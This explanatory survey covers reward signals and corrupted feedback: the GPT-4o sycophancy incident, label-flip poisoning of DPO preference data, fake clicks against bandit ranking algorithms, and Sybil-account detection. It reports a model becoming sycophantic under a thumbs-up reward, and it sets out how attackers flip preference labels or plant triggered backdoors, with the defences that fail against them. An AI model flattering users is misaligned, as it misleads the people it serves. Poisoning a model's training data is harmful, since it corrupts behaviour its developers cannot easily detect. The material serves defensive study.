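The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

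An invented example shows how a change in weights can have this effect:

| Reply | Quality | User approval | Score with 80% weight on quality | Score with 60% weight on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattery | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Neither reply has changed, but the flattering one now gets the higher score, so training makes flattery more common.

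OpenAI doesn't blame fake ratings, and its explanation works without them. Real users can sincerely like a reply that is bad for them. Removing fake accounts would not correct this, and neither would collecting more honest ratings, because if most people prefer agreeable answers, a larger sample only measures that preference more precisely.

In a small A/B test before the launch, users seemed to like the new model, but the test relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped to cause the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

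The case doesn't show how much harm the ratings did on their own, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI still considers the ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It promised to test new models specifically for sycophancy, and to stop a launch over concerns about behaviour even when the A/B tests look good.

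## Random errors and deliberate flips in preference labels

Someone who compares two chatbot replies may click on the worse one by accident or on purpose, and a single wrong label in the log doesn't show which. The difference appears across thousands of wrong labels, because accidents change votes for both replies, while someone who wants reply B to win changes only the votes for reply A.

Developers often collect these comparisons first and train on them afterwards. Researchers call this offline learning because the dataset stays fixed while the model learns.

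### One preference, two kinds of error

Suppose a share p of people prefer reply A to reply B, and each vote has the same chance ρ of entering the log the wrong way round. A recorded vote for A then comes either from someone who preferred A, with no error, or from someone who preferred B, with an error:

recorded share for A = (1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p) = (1 − 2ρ)p + ρ

If 60% of people prefer A and 10% of votes flip, the recorded share is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.10 = 58%. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

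recorded share − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(p − ½)

Random flips therefore shrink A's margin over a tie, here from 10 percentage points to 8. A stays ahead if ρ is below one half. At one half the votes are no better than coin tosses, and above it the order reverses.

A developer who knows ρ can undo the shrinkage:

p = (recorded share − ρ) ÷ (1 − 2ρ) = (0.58 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.60

To estimate ρ, the developer could mix in some comparisons with an obvious right answer and measure how often people get them wrong. This works if people are equally careless on the other comparisons.

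Suppose this pair has 10,000 votes, 6,000 for A and 4,000 for B. Random flips at 10% change 600 votes from A to B and 400 from B to A, which leaves A with 5,800. If an adversary instead flips 1,000 votes from A to B, each side has 5,000, and one more flip puts B ahead. If the whole log holds a million labels, the adversary has flipped just 0.1% of them, so an estimate of the log's overall error rate would hardly change.

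The correction for random errors can't undo deliberate flips, and it can make the estimate worse. If the adversary flips 1,500 votes, the recorded share for A is 45%, and correcting for 10% random error lowers it to 43.75%. Random errors shrink the true margin, so the formula enlarges the recorded margin to compensate, even when the adversary's flips created that margin.

Flipping a recorded vote usually takes an insider or a hijacked account, though a hired labeller can get the same result by voting against their real opinion. An outsider with fake accounts can only add votes. If A leads B by 2,000 votes, flipping 1,000 of A's votes produces a tie, but an outsider has to add 2,000 votes for B, because each flip cuts A's lead by two and each added vote cuts it by one.

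### When more data helps

Random errors even out as votes accumulate. With 100 votes and 10% random flips, the corrected estimate of A's share is typically off by about 6 percentage points. With 10,000 votes, it is off by about 0.6. At this flip rate, the developer needs roughly 1.6 times as many votes to reach the same precision as without flips.

An adversary who controls a constant 10% of the labels produces a tie with 10,000 votes or 10 million. More data helps only if the adversary's share of the labels falls as the dataset grows. With 1,000 deliberate flips among 100,000 votes, A still gets 59%. Results on deliberate corruption therefore depend on a corruption budget, which is the largest number or share of labels the researchers assume an adversary can change.

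Random errors preserve the order of preferences but still do harm by weakening them, strong ones most. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a preference that 95% of people share shows up as 86%, and the odds fall from 19 to 1 to about 6 to 1. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that a 10% increase in flipped preferences can reduce a language model's win rate in comparisons by 30%.

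### What one flip does during training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the Bradley-Terry formula from the previous section to make each recorded winner more likely relative to the loser.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out the effect of one flipped label on DPO for a log-linear model. Such a model describes every reply with a fixed list of numbers, called features, and learns only how much weight to give each feature. Let v be the features of the recorded winner minus those of the loser, and let q be the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded label. Each label pulls the weights in some direction:

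pull of the original label = β(1 − q) × v

pull of the flipped label = −βq × v

change caused by the flip = −β × v

The last line does not depend on the probability q. If the model gives the original label 70%, that label pulls with a strength of 0.3, and the flipped label pulls with a strength of 0.7 in the opposite direction. At 99%, the strengths are 0.01 and 0.99. In both cases the flip changes the pull by 1, before multiplying by β and v, so it has the same effect at every stage of training. An attacker can calculate this effect in advance, and a defender can calculate how large it could be.

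The changes from individual flips add up. If an attacker flips K labels at random, the total change is about K times the average change, plus a chance fluctuation that grows only with the square root of K. The first part is the shrinkage again, which a developer who knows the error rate can estimate and cancel. If every v has length 1 and β is 1, 10,000 random flips produce a fluctuation of about 100, while 10,000 flips chosen to point the same way produce a change of 10,000.

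How well chosen flips can line up depends on the dataset. Yang, Xu and Lai show that K flips can't change the total pull by more than

B × √(K + μK(K − 1))

where B is the largest change that any one flip can cause, and μ is the largest overlap between the directions of any two flips, from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (along the same line). With 100 flips, the limit is 10B if μ is 0, about 33B if μ is 0.1, and 100B if μ is 1. An attacker who needs more than this will fail, however carefully they choose.

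The limit probably gives little protection in practice. A model with 384 features allows at most 384 mutually perpendicular directions, and a dataset may hold hundreds of thousands of pairs. Two of those pairs will almost certainly be near copies, which pushes μ close to 1.

### How many labels an attack needs

Suppose the attacker has a particular target model in mind. At that target, the honest labels still pull the weights away, and the flips have to cancel this pull. No flip can contribute more than 2β if the features of each reply have length at most 1, so

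number of flips ≥ honest pull ÷ 2β

If the honest pull is 1,000 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 5,000 flips, and more if the flips don't align perfectly. The honest pull is a sum over the dataset, so doubling the number of similar honest pairs roughly doubles the minimum number of flips.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied attackers who add preference pairs instead of flipping existing labels. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the system and could invent a pair of replies with any difference in features. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the number of added pairs the attack needs still grows in proportion to the existing dataset. If an attack takes 1,000 added pairs against 10,000 honest ones, it would take about 100,000 against a million. A real attacker would know less about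 the system and so would probably need more pairs.

Nika and colleagues also compared DPO with the older method of training a separate reward model first. Their results suggest that the further the target is from the starting model, the more DPO tends to stay near that model compared with the older method.

If the number of corrupted pairs an attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of honest pairs, that seems to contradict the experiments of Souly and colleagues, in which 250 poisoned documents worked regardless of the amount of clean text. The simple model can account for both, because honest pairs that don't contain the attacker's secret phrase don't counteract the poisoned ones. The attacker would have to add pairs containing the phrase, because flipping the labels on existing pairs can't teach the system being trained about a phrase that doesn't appear in them.

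Tests of the flipping attack have been small or extreme. In one, Yang and colleagues took 50 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset based on Reddit, and flipped seven. Their program then found exactly those seven by working out which flips would produce the resulting model. This shows that the search works, but the researchers had guaranteed that a solution existed, so the test doesn't show how many flips an attacker would need for a goal of their own.

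*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), a later study by the same three researchers, considered an attacker with a harder goal. The attacker tried to move the model as far from its starting point as honest training would, but in the opposite direction. On 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, flipping 5% of the labels left 67% to 70% of honest training's effect uncancelled, and flipping 30% left 10% to 17%.

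Reversing everything a model learns therefore takes a large share of the data, but a small share can still do harm. In the first example, where the adversary cared about only one preference, 0.1% was enough to produce a tie.

### Defences and their assumptions

The simplest defence applies the correction for random flips to the training loss. If ε is the assumed flip rate, the corrected loss for a pair is

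[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] ÷ (1 − 2ε)

On average this equals the loss on clean labels, provided that every label has the same independent chance of flipping.

People mislabel some pairs more often than others. For example, they are more likely to misjudge two long replies than two short ones. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate a separate flip rate for each pair, based on the length of the replies, how predictable the text is to the model, and how strong the model's preference for one reply is. Their method first trains the language model for a while, then alternates between updating the flip rates and updating the model.

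The two corrections can give the same label very different weights in training. If the model assigns a recorded label a probability of 20% and the flip rate is 10%, ordinary DPO gives the label a weight of 0.80. The fixed correction raises this to 0.93 to make up for shrinkage, while the method of Xu and colleagues lowers it to 0.49 because a surprising label is more likely to be an error. At an estimated flip rate of 50%, their method ignores the label, and above 50% it can train the model on the opposite preference.

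Estimating flip rates suits honest mistakes that depend on the content. Xu and colleagues claim that a model trained this way learns what it would from clean data, but only if the estimated flip rates are accurate. An attacker, however, doesn't have to flip the pairs that people find hard to judge. If the model has already learned from coordinated flips, it will also assign low probability to the honest labels and may give them less weight.

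Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, make no assumption about which labels are wrong. Their adversary can inspect the whole dataset and alter up to a share ε of it, including the replies as well as the labels. Their method learns a reward model by starting with every weight at zero, selecting the share 1 − ε of pairs that the current model fits best, and refitting the model to those pairs. It repeats the selection and refitting until the fit barely improves. It then chooses a policy cautiously, allowing for the remaining uncertainty about the rewards.

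Dropping the labels that fit worst can backfire, as it did with coordinated clicks on recommendations. Mandal and colleagues' guarantee also depends on the assumption that the dataset covers the possible comparisons well. When every subject has plenty of honest labels, a small set of false ones can't change the model much without making many honest ones fit badly. But false labels that make up a tiny share of the whole dataset can still dominate a subject with few honest labels.

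The bounds on the possible loss are weaker under weaker assumptions about coverage. Under the strongest assumption, the bound falls almost in proportion to ε, the corrupted share of the data. Under the two weaker assumptions, it falls with the square root or the fourth root of ε. Reducing the corrupted share from 1% to 0.01% would therefore cut the three bounds by factors of about 40, 10 and 3. If ε stays the same, more data cannot bring any of the bounds to zero.

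### Removing the most influential pairs

The robust method of Yang, Xu and Lai removes the pairs that could do the most damage if someone had flipped their labels, without trying to find which labels are false. It scores each pair by the size of the change that a flip would cause, which is β times the length of v. Flipping a label reverses v but doesn't alter its length, so an attacker who can only flip labels cannot lower a pair's score. The developer chooses a number K that should be at least as large as the number of flips, and removes the K pairs with the highest scores.

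Let N be the number of pairs, S the sum of the K highest scores, and δ the highest score that remains. Compared with ordinary DPO on clean data, the average pull can then be wrong by at most

(Kδ + S) ÷ N + Kδ ÷ (N − K)

The first part of the limit accounts for the honest information lost with the removed pairs, and the second accounts for flips among the remaining pairs. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and K is 100. If the removed pairs have an average score of 1.5 and the highest remaining score is 1.2, the limit is 0.027 + 0.012 = 0.039.

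Without any defence, the worst 100 flips could change the average pull by S ÷ N, or 0.015. Removing pairs has a weaker guarantee than doing nothing, whatever the dataset, because the first term of the removal guarantee already includes S ÷ N. The bound alone is therefore no reason to remove pairs, but removal can still help, since the first term is a worst case and training on the remaining pairs may give almost the same result as training on the full set.

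The evidence for the defence therefore has to come from experiments. Yang and colleagues trained on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences and flipped 48,000 of them, or 30%. They chose this rate as a severe test, not an estimate of the rate in practice. A small language model converted each prompt and reply into 384 features, and training adjusted only the weights on these features. In 35,256 of the pairs, the two replies had identical features, so flipping the label had no effect. The features were probably identical because the model processed only the first 256 tokens (words or parts of words), which a long prompt could fill before the reply began.

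The table shows how far each trained model is from one trained by ordinary DPO on clean data, measured by the KL divergence between the probabilities the two models give to 100 candidate replies. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical, and it doesn't measure how good the replies are. For "most influential flips", the attacker flipped the pairs with the highest scores, and for "targeted flips", the attacker tried to reverse what the model learned.

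| Training method | Clean data | Random flips | Most influential flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correction for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Less weight for surprising labels | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Removal of K pairs | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty for moving from the start | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
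| Removal and penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Method for changing populations (WDPO) | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

With ordinary DPO, the same number of flips did seven times as much damage when an attacker chose them as when they were random. The correction for random flips was by far the best method against random flips, but it was the worst against targeted ones and nearly quadrupled their damage. The earlier arithmetic applies here on a larger scale. At a flip rate of 30%, the correction multiplies every recorded margin by 2.5, including the false ones.

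Giving less weight to labels that the model assigned a low probability did almost as badly. After training on the targeted flips, the model probably assigned a low probability to some genuine labels too.

Removing the K most influential pairs worked very well against an attacker who had flipped exactly those pairs. This was close to the best case for the defence, because it removed every false label and the only remaining harm was the loss of honest information. Against the targeted attacker, the defence removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and left the model further from the clean one than no defence did.

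Most of the protection against targeted flips came from the penalty, which keeps the weights close to their starting values. The penalty alone cut the damage from 0.289 to 0.130, and removing pairs as well cut it only to 0.118. With WDPO, an existing method designed for populations whose preferences change, the damage was 0.103. WDPO also penalises movement from the starting point, and its results barely differ between clean and poisoned data. These methods seem to resist false labels partly by learning less from all labels.

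### The cost when there is little or no attack

The zeros for clean data in the table apply when the developer knows there was no attack and removes nothing. If the developer expects 48,000 flips and there are none, removal moves the model by 0.018. Giving the most influential pairs less weight instead of removing them moves it by 0.007, but this protects less well against flips of those pairs, with a result of 0.064 compared with 0.018 for removal.

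A developer who expects only a few per cent of labels to be false could do more harm by using the penalty than by leaving it out. When Yang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in their three-dataset test, models trained with the penalty ended up at least twice as far from the clean model as those trained by ordinary DPO. At 10% the results were mixed, and at 20% and 30% the penalty clearly helped.

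The developer also can't easily find out how large K should be. The guarantee fails if K is smaller than the actual number of flipped labels, but a larger K discards more honest data. In another test with 20% of labels flipped, Yang and colleagues tried values of K from 0% to 32% of the data. Without the penalty, the model generally got worse as K increased. With the penalty, the method beat ordinary DPO at every value of K, including 0%, where it removes no data.

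### From simple models to large ones

Flipping a label has a fixed effect only if the model's features are fixed. A large language model's internal representation of a reply changes during training, so the effect of a flip changes too. A pair that looks harmless at the start may become influential later.

Yang and colleagues made a first attempt at this problem with a neural network that had one layer of eight units. At 30% targeted flips, ordinary DPO was 0.213 from the clean model. Removing pairs raised this distance to 0.297, the penalty lowered it to 0.141, and the two together lowered it to 0.115. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered the combined figure to 0.106. The pattern matches the simpler model, but this network is far smaller than models with billions of parameters, and the guarantees don't cover even a network this small.

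Several groups have poisoned preference data for language models. Nika and colleagues cite Rando and Tramèr, who planted hidden behaviours that a trigger activates, and Baumgärtner and others, who added new preference pairs. Yang and colleagues also list PoisonBench, a benchmark of how vulnerable large language models are to poisoned data, among the experiments that found such attacks effective.

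These experiments show that the threat extends beyond simple models, but they don't confirm the theorems' minimum numbers of flips. A developer who calculated that an attack on a log-linear model needs 5,000 flips couldn't treat that number as a safety margin for a chatbot. They would have to poison a copy of the training data and measure the effect separately for subjects with many honest comparisons and those with few.

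## Fake clicks in a ranking that updates as it learns

A ranking that updates as it learns determines what people see, and therefore which clicks it can learn from next. This gives it a weakness that training on a fixed set of votes doesn't have, since a false vote there doesn't change which honest votes are in the set. If a few fake visitors make a good product look bad, the platform moves it down the page, where few real customers will see it and provide the clicks that would correct the mistake.

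Researchers study this as a bandit problem. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only the result of that choice. It has to balance trying options it knows little about against using the one that looks best so far.

### Customers who start at the top

*Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) models a shop that shows n products in some order to T visitors, one after another. A real customer looks at the first product and clicks on it with a fixed probability that the shop doesn't know. After a click, the customer stops. A customer who doesn't click either leaves or looks at the next product. The shop sees which product, if any, each visitor clicked on and how far down the list they looked.

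Up to F of the visitors are fake. They can click on any product or deliberately click on nothing, and the shop can't tell them from real customers. Sellers have a motive to fake clicks. Golrezaei and colleagues cite a BuzzFeed report that some Amazon sellers paid $10,000 a month to reach the top positions.

The best ranking puts the products with the highest click probabilities first. Suppose product A has a click rate of 10% and product B 8%, and half of the customers who don't click on the first product leave. With A first, the chance of a click is 10% + 90% × ½ × 8% = 13.6%. With B first, it is 12.6%, so the wrong order costs one click per 100 customers. Regret is the total of these losses:

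regret = expected real clicks with the best ranking − expected real clicks with the rankings the shop used

Every learner has some regret, because it has to show inferior products to find out that they are inferior. A good learner makes fewer mistakes over time, so its regret grows only with the logarithm of T. If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner keeps making the same mistake.

### How early fakes bury a good product

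A standard bandit algorithm, Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), gives each product a score and puts the highest first:

score = observed click rate + √(ln T ÷ views)

The second term is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as a product gets more views. Suppose a million people visit, so ln T is 13.8, and each looks only at the top product. If they are all real, UCB shows B about 24,500 times and A the rest of the time, for a regret of about 490 clicks.

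Now suppose the first 5,000 visitors are fakes who never click, and the next 250 are fakes who click on B. The table shows what happens on average.

| Visitors so far | A: clicks / views | A's score | B: clicks / views | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fakes | 0 / 50 | 52.6% | 0 / 50 | 52.6% |
| 5,000 fakes | 0 / 2,500 | 7.4% | 0 / 2,500 | 7.4% |
| 250 more fakes | 0 / 2,500 | 7.4% | 250 / 2,750 | 16.2% |
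| 10,000 real customers | 0 / 2,500 | 7.4% | 1,050 / 12,750 | 11.5% |
| All the other customers | 0 / 2,500 | 7.4% | 79,830 / 997,500 | 8.4% |

At first, UCB alternates between the products because their scores are equal. After the fake clicks on B, it shows only B. Real customers bring B's score down towards its true rate of 8%, but that is still above A's score of 7.4%. A's score stays there because it can change only when someone sees A. About 0.5% of the visitors are fake, and the shop loses about 19,900 real clicks because of them.

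Fakes who only promote B do much less damage. If 250 fakes clicked on B and none withheld clicks from A, UCB would show B to real customers, few of them would click, and UCB would switch to A. Its regret would be about 820 clicks. UCB corrects an overestimate by itself, as Golrezaei and colleagues point out, but it may never correct an underestimate.

A buried product can recover if some customers look further down the page. If one customer in 20 looked at the second product, A would overtake B after about 38,000 customers, of whom 1,900 would have seen A. If A had been at the top, 1,900 customers would have been enough.

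Golrezaei and colleagues prove that the number of fakes needed can be tiny compared with the audience. In their example, every customer who sees the better product clicks on it, and half of those who see the other product click on it. With T visitors, an attack using 4(ln T)² fakes makes UCB's regret grow in proportion to T. For 10 million visitors, about 1,040 fakes would cause the loss of some 5 million clicks.

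### Attackers who alter the results

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies a more powerful attacker, who sees each choice the algorithm makes and can change the result before the algorithm receives it. Whenever the algorithm tries an option other than the attacker's target, the attacker lowers the result just enough to keep that option's average below the target's. The algorithm then tries the other options less and less, so the attacker rarely has to act, and the total change needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Raising the target's results instead would require far more change, because the attacker would have to do it in almost every round.

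In one simulation, Jun and colleagues attacked an algorithm that usually picks the best option so far and occasionally picks one at random. The algorithm chose the inferior option they were promoting 9,994 times in 10,000, compared with 6 times without the attack. Another algorithm, UCB, chose the promoted option in all but two of 10 million rounds, compared with 156 rounds without the attack.

These attacks could change a result by any amount, while a fake visitor can add only one click or one view without a click. Fake visitors also can't alter what real customers do. The simulations are therefore better evidence about someone who has broken into the shop's data systems than about a click farm.

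### Wider margins and slower decisions

In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) looked for algorithms that could withstand a limited amount of false data. One of their examples is a bot that repeatedly searches for terms that bring up a rival's advertisement but never clicks it, which makes the advertisement look unpopular.

Lykouris and colleagues began with an algorithm that tries all options in turn and works out a range of plausible values for each. When one option's whole range lies below another's, the algorithm drops it permanently. The ranges are based on few results at first, so a small number of false ones can make the algorithm drop the best option. To prevent this, they widened each range by C ÷ n, where C is the corruption budget and n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the option. C ÷ n is the most that the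 false results could have moved the option's average.

Golrezaei and colleagues use the same idea in Fake-Aware Ranking (FAR), for a shop that knows F. FAR doesn't drop products. It records that one product is better than another once their ranges no longer overlap, and always ranks them in that order afterwards. The range for a product extends on either side of its observed click rate by

√(ln(2nT ÷ δ) ÷ views) + F ÷ views

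where δ is a small number that controls the risk of error, set at 1 ÷ (nT). When FAR has not yet found which of several products is best, it shows the one with the fewest views first.

With F set to 5,250, FAR would need more than a million views each of products A and B to separate them. Over a million visitors, it would therefore show them equally often and lose about 10,000 clicks. That is half of what UCB lost to the fakes, but FAR would lose as much even without fakes. Some of this loss comes from FAR's general caution, since with F set to zero it would still need about 297,000 views of each product and lose about 5,900 clicks, compared with UCB's 490.

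### Several learners on different samples

A platform that doesn't know the corruption budget can't choose the right margin. Lykouris and colleagues solve this by running several learners in parallel. For each choice, the algorithm randomly picks one learner to make it and learn from the result. It picks the first about half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. The later learners decide slowly, but they receive few of the false results.

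The thirteenth learner handles one visitor in 8,192, so with 5,250 fakes it should receive fewer than one on average. When it rejects an option, all the faster learners must reject it too. However, it handles only about 122 of a million visitors.

Golrezaei and colleagues adapted this method to rankings, in an algorithm called Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning (FORC). A slow learner passes the orderings it has established to the faster ones. If a faster learner has already recorded the opposite, FORC replaces that learner's ordering with a slower learner's.

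FORC also passes evidence from the fast learners to the slow ones, but at a much lower weight. The thirteenth learner counts each visitor from a faster learner as 1/8,192 of a visitor, so all 5,250 fakes together would count as less than one visitor, while the other visitors would roughly double its evidence. This sharing matters most for products low on the page, which the slow learner's own few visitors may never reach.

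### How the loss grows with the number of fakes

Later research reduced how much performance an algorithm loses by not knowing the budget. The algorithm in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) never drops an option permanently. It works in increasingly long periods, tries poor-looking options less often, and bases each period's choices only on results from the one before. A good option that early fake clicks made look poor therefore gets another chance.

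In the table, K is the number of options, Δ is the gap between a better and a worse option, and Σ sums the terms for the different gaps. The formulas leave out constant factors, and most leave out some logarithms.

| Method | Needs to know the budget? | Limit on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues, wider ranges | Yes | Σ (C + log T) ÷ Δ |
| Lykouris and colleagues, several learners | No | K × C × Σ 1 ÷ Δ |
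| Gupta and colleagues | No | K × C + Σ 1 ÷ Δ |
| FAR | Yes | n²F + Σ log(nT) ÷ Δ |
| FORC | No | (n²F + log T) × Σ log(nT) ÷ Δ |

In every row, the part of the limit due to false data grows in proportion to the budget. The rows differ mainly in whether the budget is added to the ordinary loss from learning or multiplied by it. Suppose there are ten options, the best leads each of the others by 0.1, and the budget C is 1,000. Without constants and logarithms, the limit is 900,000 for Lykouris and colleagues' several learners and about 10,000 for Gupta and colleagues' algorithm.

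No algorithm can avoid some loss in proportion to C. In an example from Lykouris and colleagues, an attacker makes two options look identical for the first C rounds. The algorithm can only guess during those rounds, so if one option in fact always succeeds and the other always fails, it loses about C ÷ 2.

These limits also depend on what the attacker can see. Lykouris and colleagues' attacker has to prepare any changes before the algorithm makes its random choice, and every prepared change counts towards C, even if the algorithm picks another option. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) prove that the problem is fundamentally harder when the attacker sees the choice first, as Jun and colleagues' attacker does. When C is unknown, one of their algorithms has a limit of √(KT) + KC². With ten options and a million rounds, the first term is about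 3,200, and raising the attacker's budget C from 10 to 100 increases the second term from 1,000 to 100,000.

*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that algorithms that make no assumption about how results arise are also vulnerable. It proves that an attacker who can alter results can mislead any algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero, and that the total alteration needed becomes negligible compared with the number of rounds, T.

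Researchers have also extended the defences to other kinds of choice. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) lists work on options that people compare in pairs and on several learners that share information. It also claims to be the first study of robust algorithms for customers who examine a list from the top, although Golrezaei and colleagues studied a version of that problem five years earlier.

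### Testing the ranking algorithms

Golrezaei and colleagues compared UCB, FAR and FORC in 100 simulations with ten products and 2 million visitors. Click rates ranged from 2% to 30%, and customers looked at no more than four products. About 20,000 visitors were fake, and they made up three-quarters of the early traffic until they ran out. They tried to push the sixth and seventh best products into the top four by clicking on them and ignoring rival products.

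UCB soon put both promoted products in the top four and kept them there. FAR and FORC eventually found the right ranking, and FORC had less regret than FAR even though it wasn't given the number of fakes. In one run, after 50,000 visitors, FORC's fastest learner still ranked the promoted products too high. By 150,000 visitors, the fourth learner had found that the best product beat the sixth, and FORC discarded the fastest learner's ordering.

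The simulations are more useful than the proofs here, because with ten products and this many fakes, the proven limit on FAR's regret is over 7 million clicks, more than three times the number of visitors. But in the simulations, Golrezaei and colleagues used narrower ranges than the proofs require. For example, FAR allowed for only half the actual number of fakes. FORC's advantage could therefore depend on these settings, or on the fakes all arriving early.

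### The price of caution

Early in the simulations, UCB had less regret than either robust algorithm. It settled on a ranking quickly, and even a flawed ranking was better than continuing to test poor products on customers.

Allowing for fake clicks delays a shop's conclusions most when a product is new. If the shop allows for 5,250 fakes, that many could change the click rate of a product with 10 million views by about 0.05 percentage points, but could account for the entire record of a new product with 5,000 views. To confirm that a new product leads by two percentage points, the shop would need more than 262,500 views of it just to make the allowance for fakes smaller than the lead.

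Who bears this burden depends on the algorithm's design. When FAR can't yet tell which products are better, it gives priority to those with few views. This gives good new products a chance, but customers also see more bad ones. A seller might exploit this by relisting an old product as new. If the shop put unproven products at the bottom instead, customers would see fewer bad products, but good new ones would have to wait to be seen.

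The allowance is especially large because FAR applies the full F to every product, since the shop doesn't know which ones the fakes will target. If the shop could be sure that no more than 500 of the million visitors were fake, it could use a smaller F. FAR would then separate A from B after about 780,000 visitors, and its regret would fall from about 10,000 clicks to 7,800.

The guarantees for FAR and FORC also assume that real customers' click rates stay the same. If a product suddenly becomes popular, the first real clicks look much like an attack, and an algorithm that allows for many fakes will be slow to respond. The model also leaves out herding, so a robust ranking could still learn from real clicks that the fakes had influenced.

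## Finding accounts controlled by one operator

The robust ranking algorithms learn faster when they have to allow for fewer fake visitors. A platform can reduce the number of fake visitors by finding fake accounts and leaving their clicks out of the log. Since a fake profile can look genuine on its own, LinkedIn sorts accounts that share characteristics into groups and judges each group as a whole, according to @Scale's *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (2016).

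### One person with many identities

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this problem its name. The paper is about networks in which people store copies of their files on several strangers' computers, in case one of the strangers cheats. The extra copies give no protection if one cheat poses as all the strangers.

Douceur asked whether newcomers to a network could prove that they were separate people without a trusted authority to vouch for them. The network could make each newcomer solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. But it has to admit people with slow computers, so someone whose computer is ten times as powerful can pass as ten people. The network also has to test everyone at the same moment, because otherwise one computer can solve the puzzles one after another and pass as any number of people.

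Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either. If three members can admit a newcomer, three cheats can admit as many fake accounts as they like. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, which covered 90 papers, also found no general solution.

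Social platforms can act as the central authority, but most check little more than a phone number, and the Cambridge price index showed that this check is cheap to get past. Requiring identity documents would be stricter, but it would exclude people who have none or who need to stay anonymous. Platforms therefore also look for signs that one operator controls several accounts after those accounts have been opened.

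### Trust that spreads along friendships

Tuenti was once Spain's largest social network, with about 11 million users. It employed 14 people full-time to deal with fake accounts, mostly by checking accounts that users had reported, but only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, describe SybilRank, a system that ranked Tuenti's accounts so that staff could check the most suspicious first.

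SybilRank relies on the assumption that fake accounts have few friendships with real users. It begins by dividing a fixed amount of "trust" among accounts that staff have confirmed as real. At each step, every account passes on all its trust in equal parts to its friends:

new trust of an account = sum, over its friends, of (friend's trust ÷ friend's number of friends)

After a limited number of steps, SybilRank divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result.

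The table follows an example from Cao and colleagues, with the accounts renamed. R1 to R5 are real, F1 to F4 are fake, and the only friendship linking the two groups is between R5 and F1. Staff have confirmed that R1 and R2 are real, and each starts with 324 units of trust.

| Account | Friends | After 1 step | After 4 steps | Per friend, after 4 steps | Per friend, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
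| R1 | R2, R5 | 108 | 93 | 46.5 | 27 |
| R2 | R1, R3, R4 | 162 | 131 | 43.7 | 27 |
| R3 | R2, R4, R5 | 108 | 144 | 48.0 | 27 |
| R4 | R2, R3 | 108 | 92 | 46.0 | 27 |
| R5 | R1, R3, F1 | 162 | 90 | 30.0 | 27 |
| F1 | R5, F2, F3 | 0 | 54 | 18.0 | 27 |
| F2 | F1, F3, F4 | 0 | 16 | 5.3 | 27 |
| F3 | F1, F2, F4 | 0 | 16 | 5.3 | 27 |
| F4 | F2, F3 | 0 | 12 | 6.0 | 27 |

In the first step, R1 gives 162 units to each of its two friends, and R2 gives 108 to each of its three. After four steps, all the real accounts rank above all the fakes, because trust can reach the fakes only through R5. SybilRank stops early because, if the process continued, trust would eventually spread until every account had 27 units per friend, and the ranking would be useless.

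Dividing by the number of friends stops fakes from moving up the ranking by befriending one another. If the friendships between fakes and real users are randomly placed and the real users are well connected, the number of fakes that outrank real users depends on the number of those friendships and only slightly on the size of the network. Creating another thousand fakes therefore achieves little unless some of them befriend real users.

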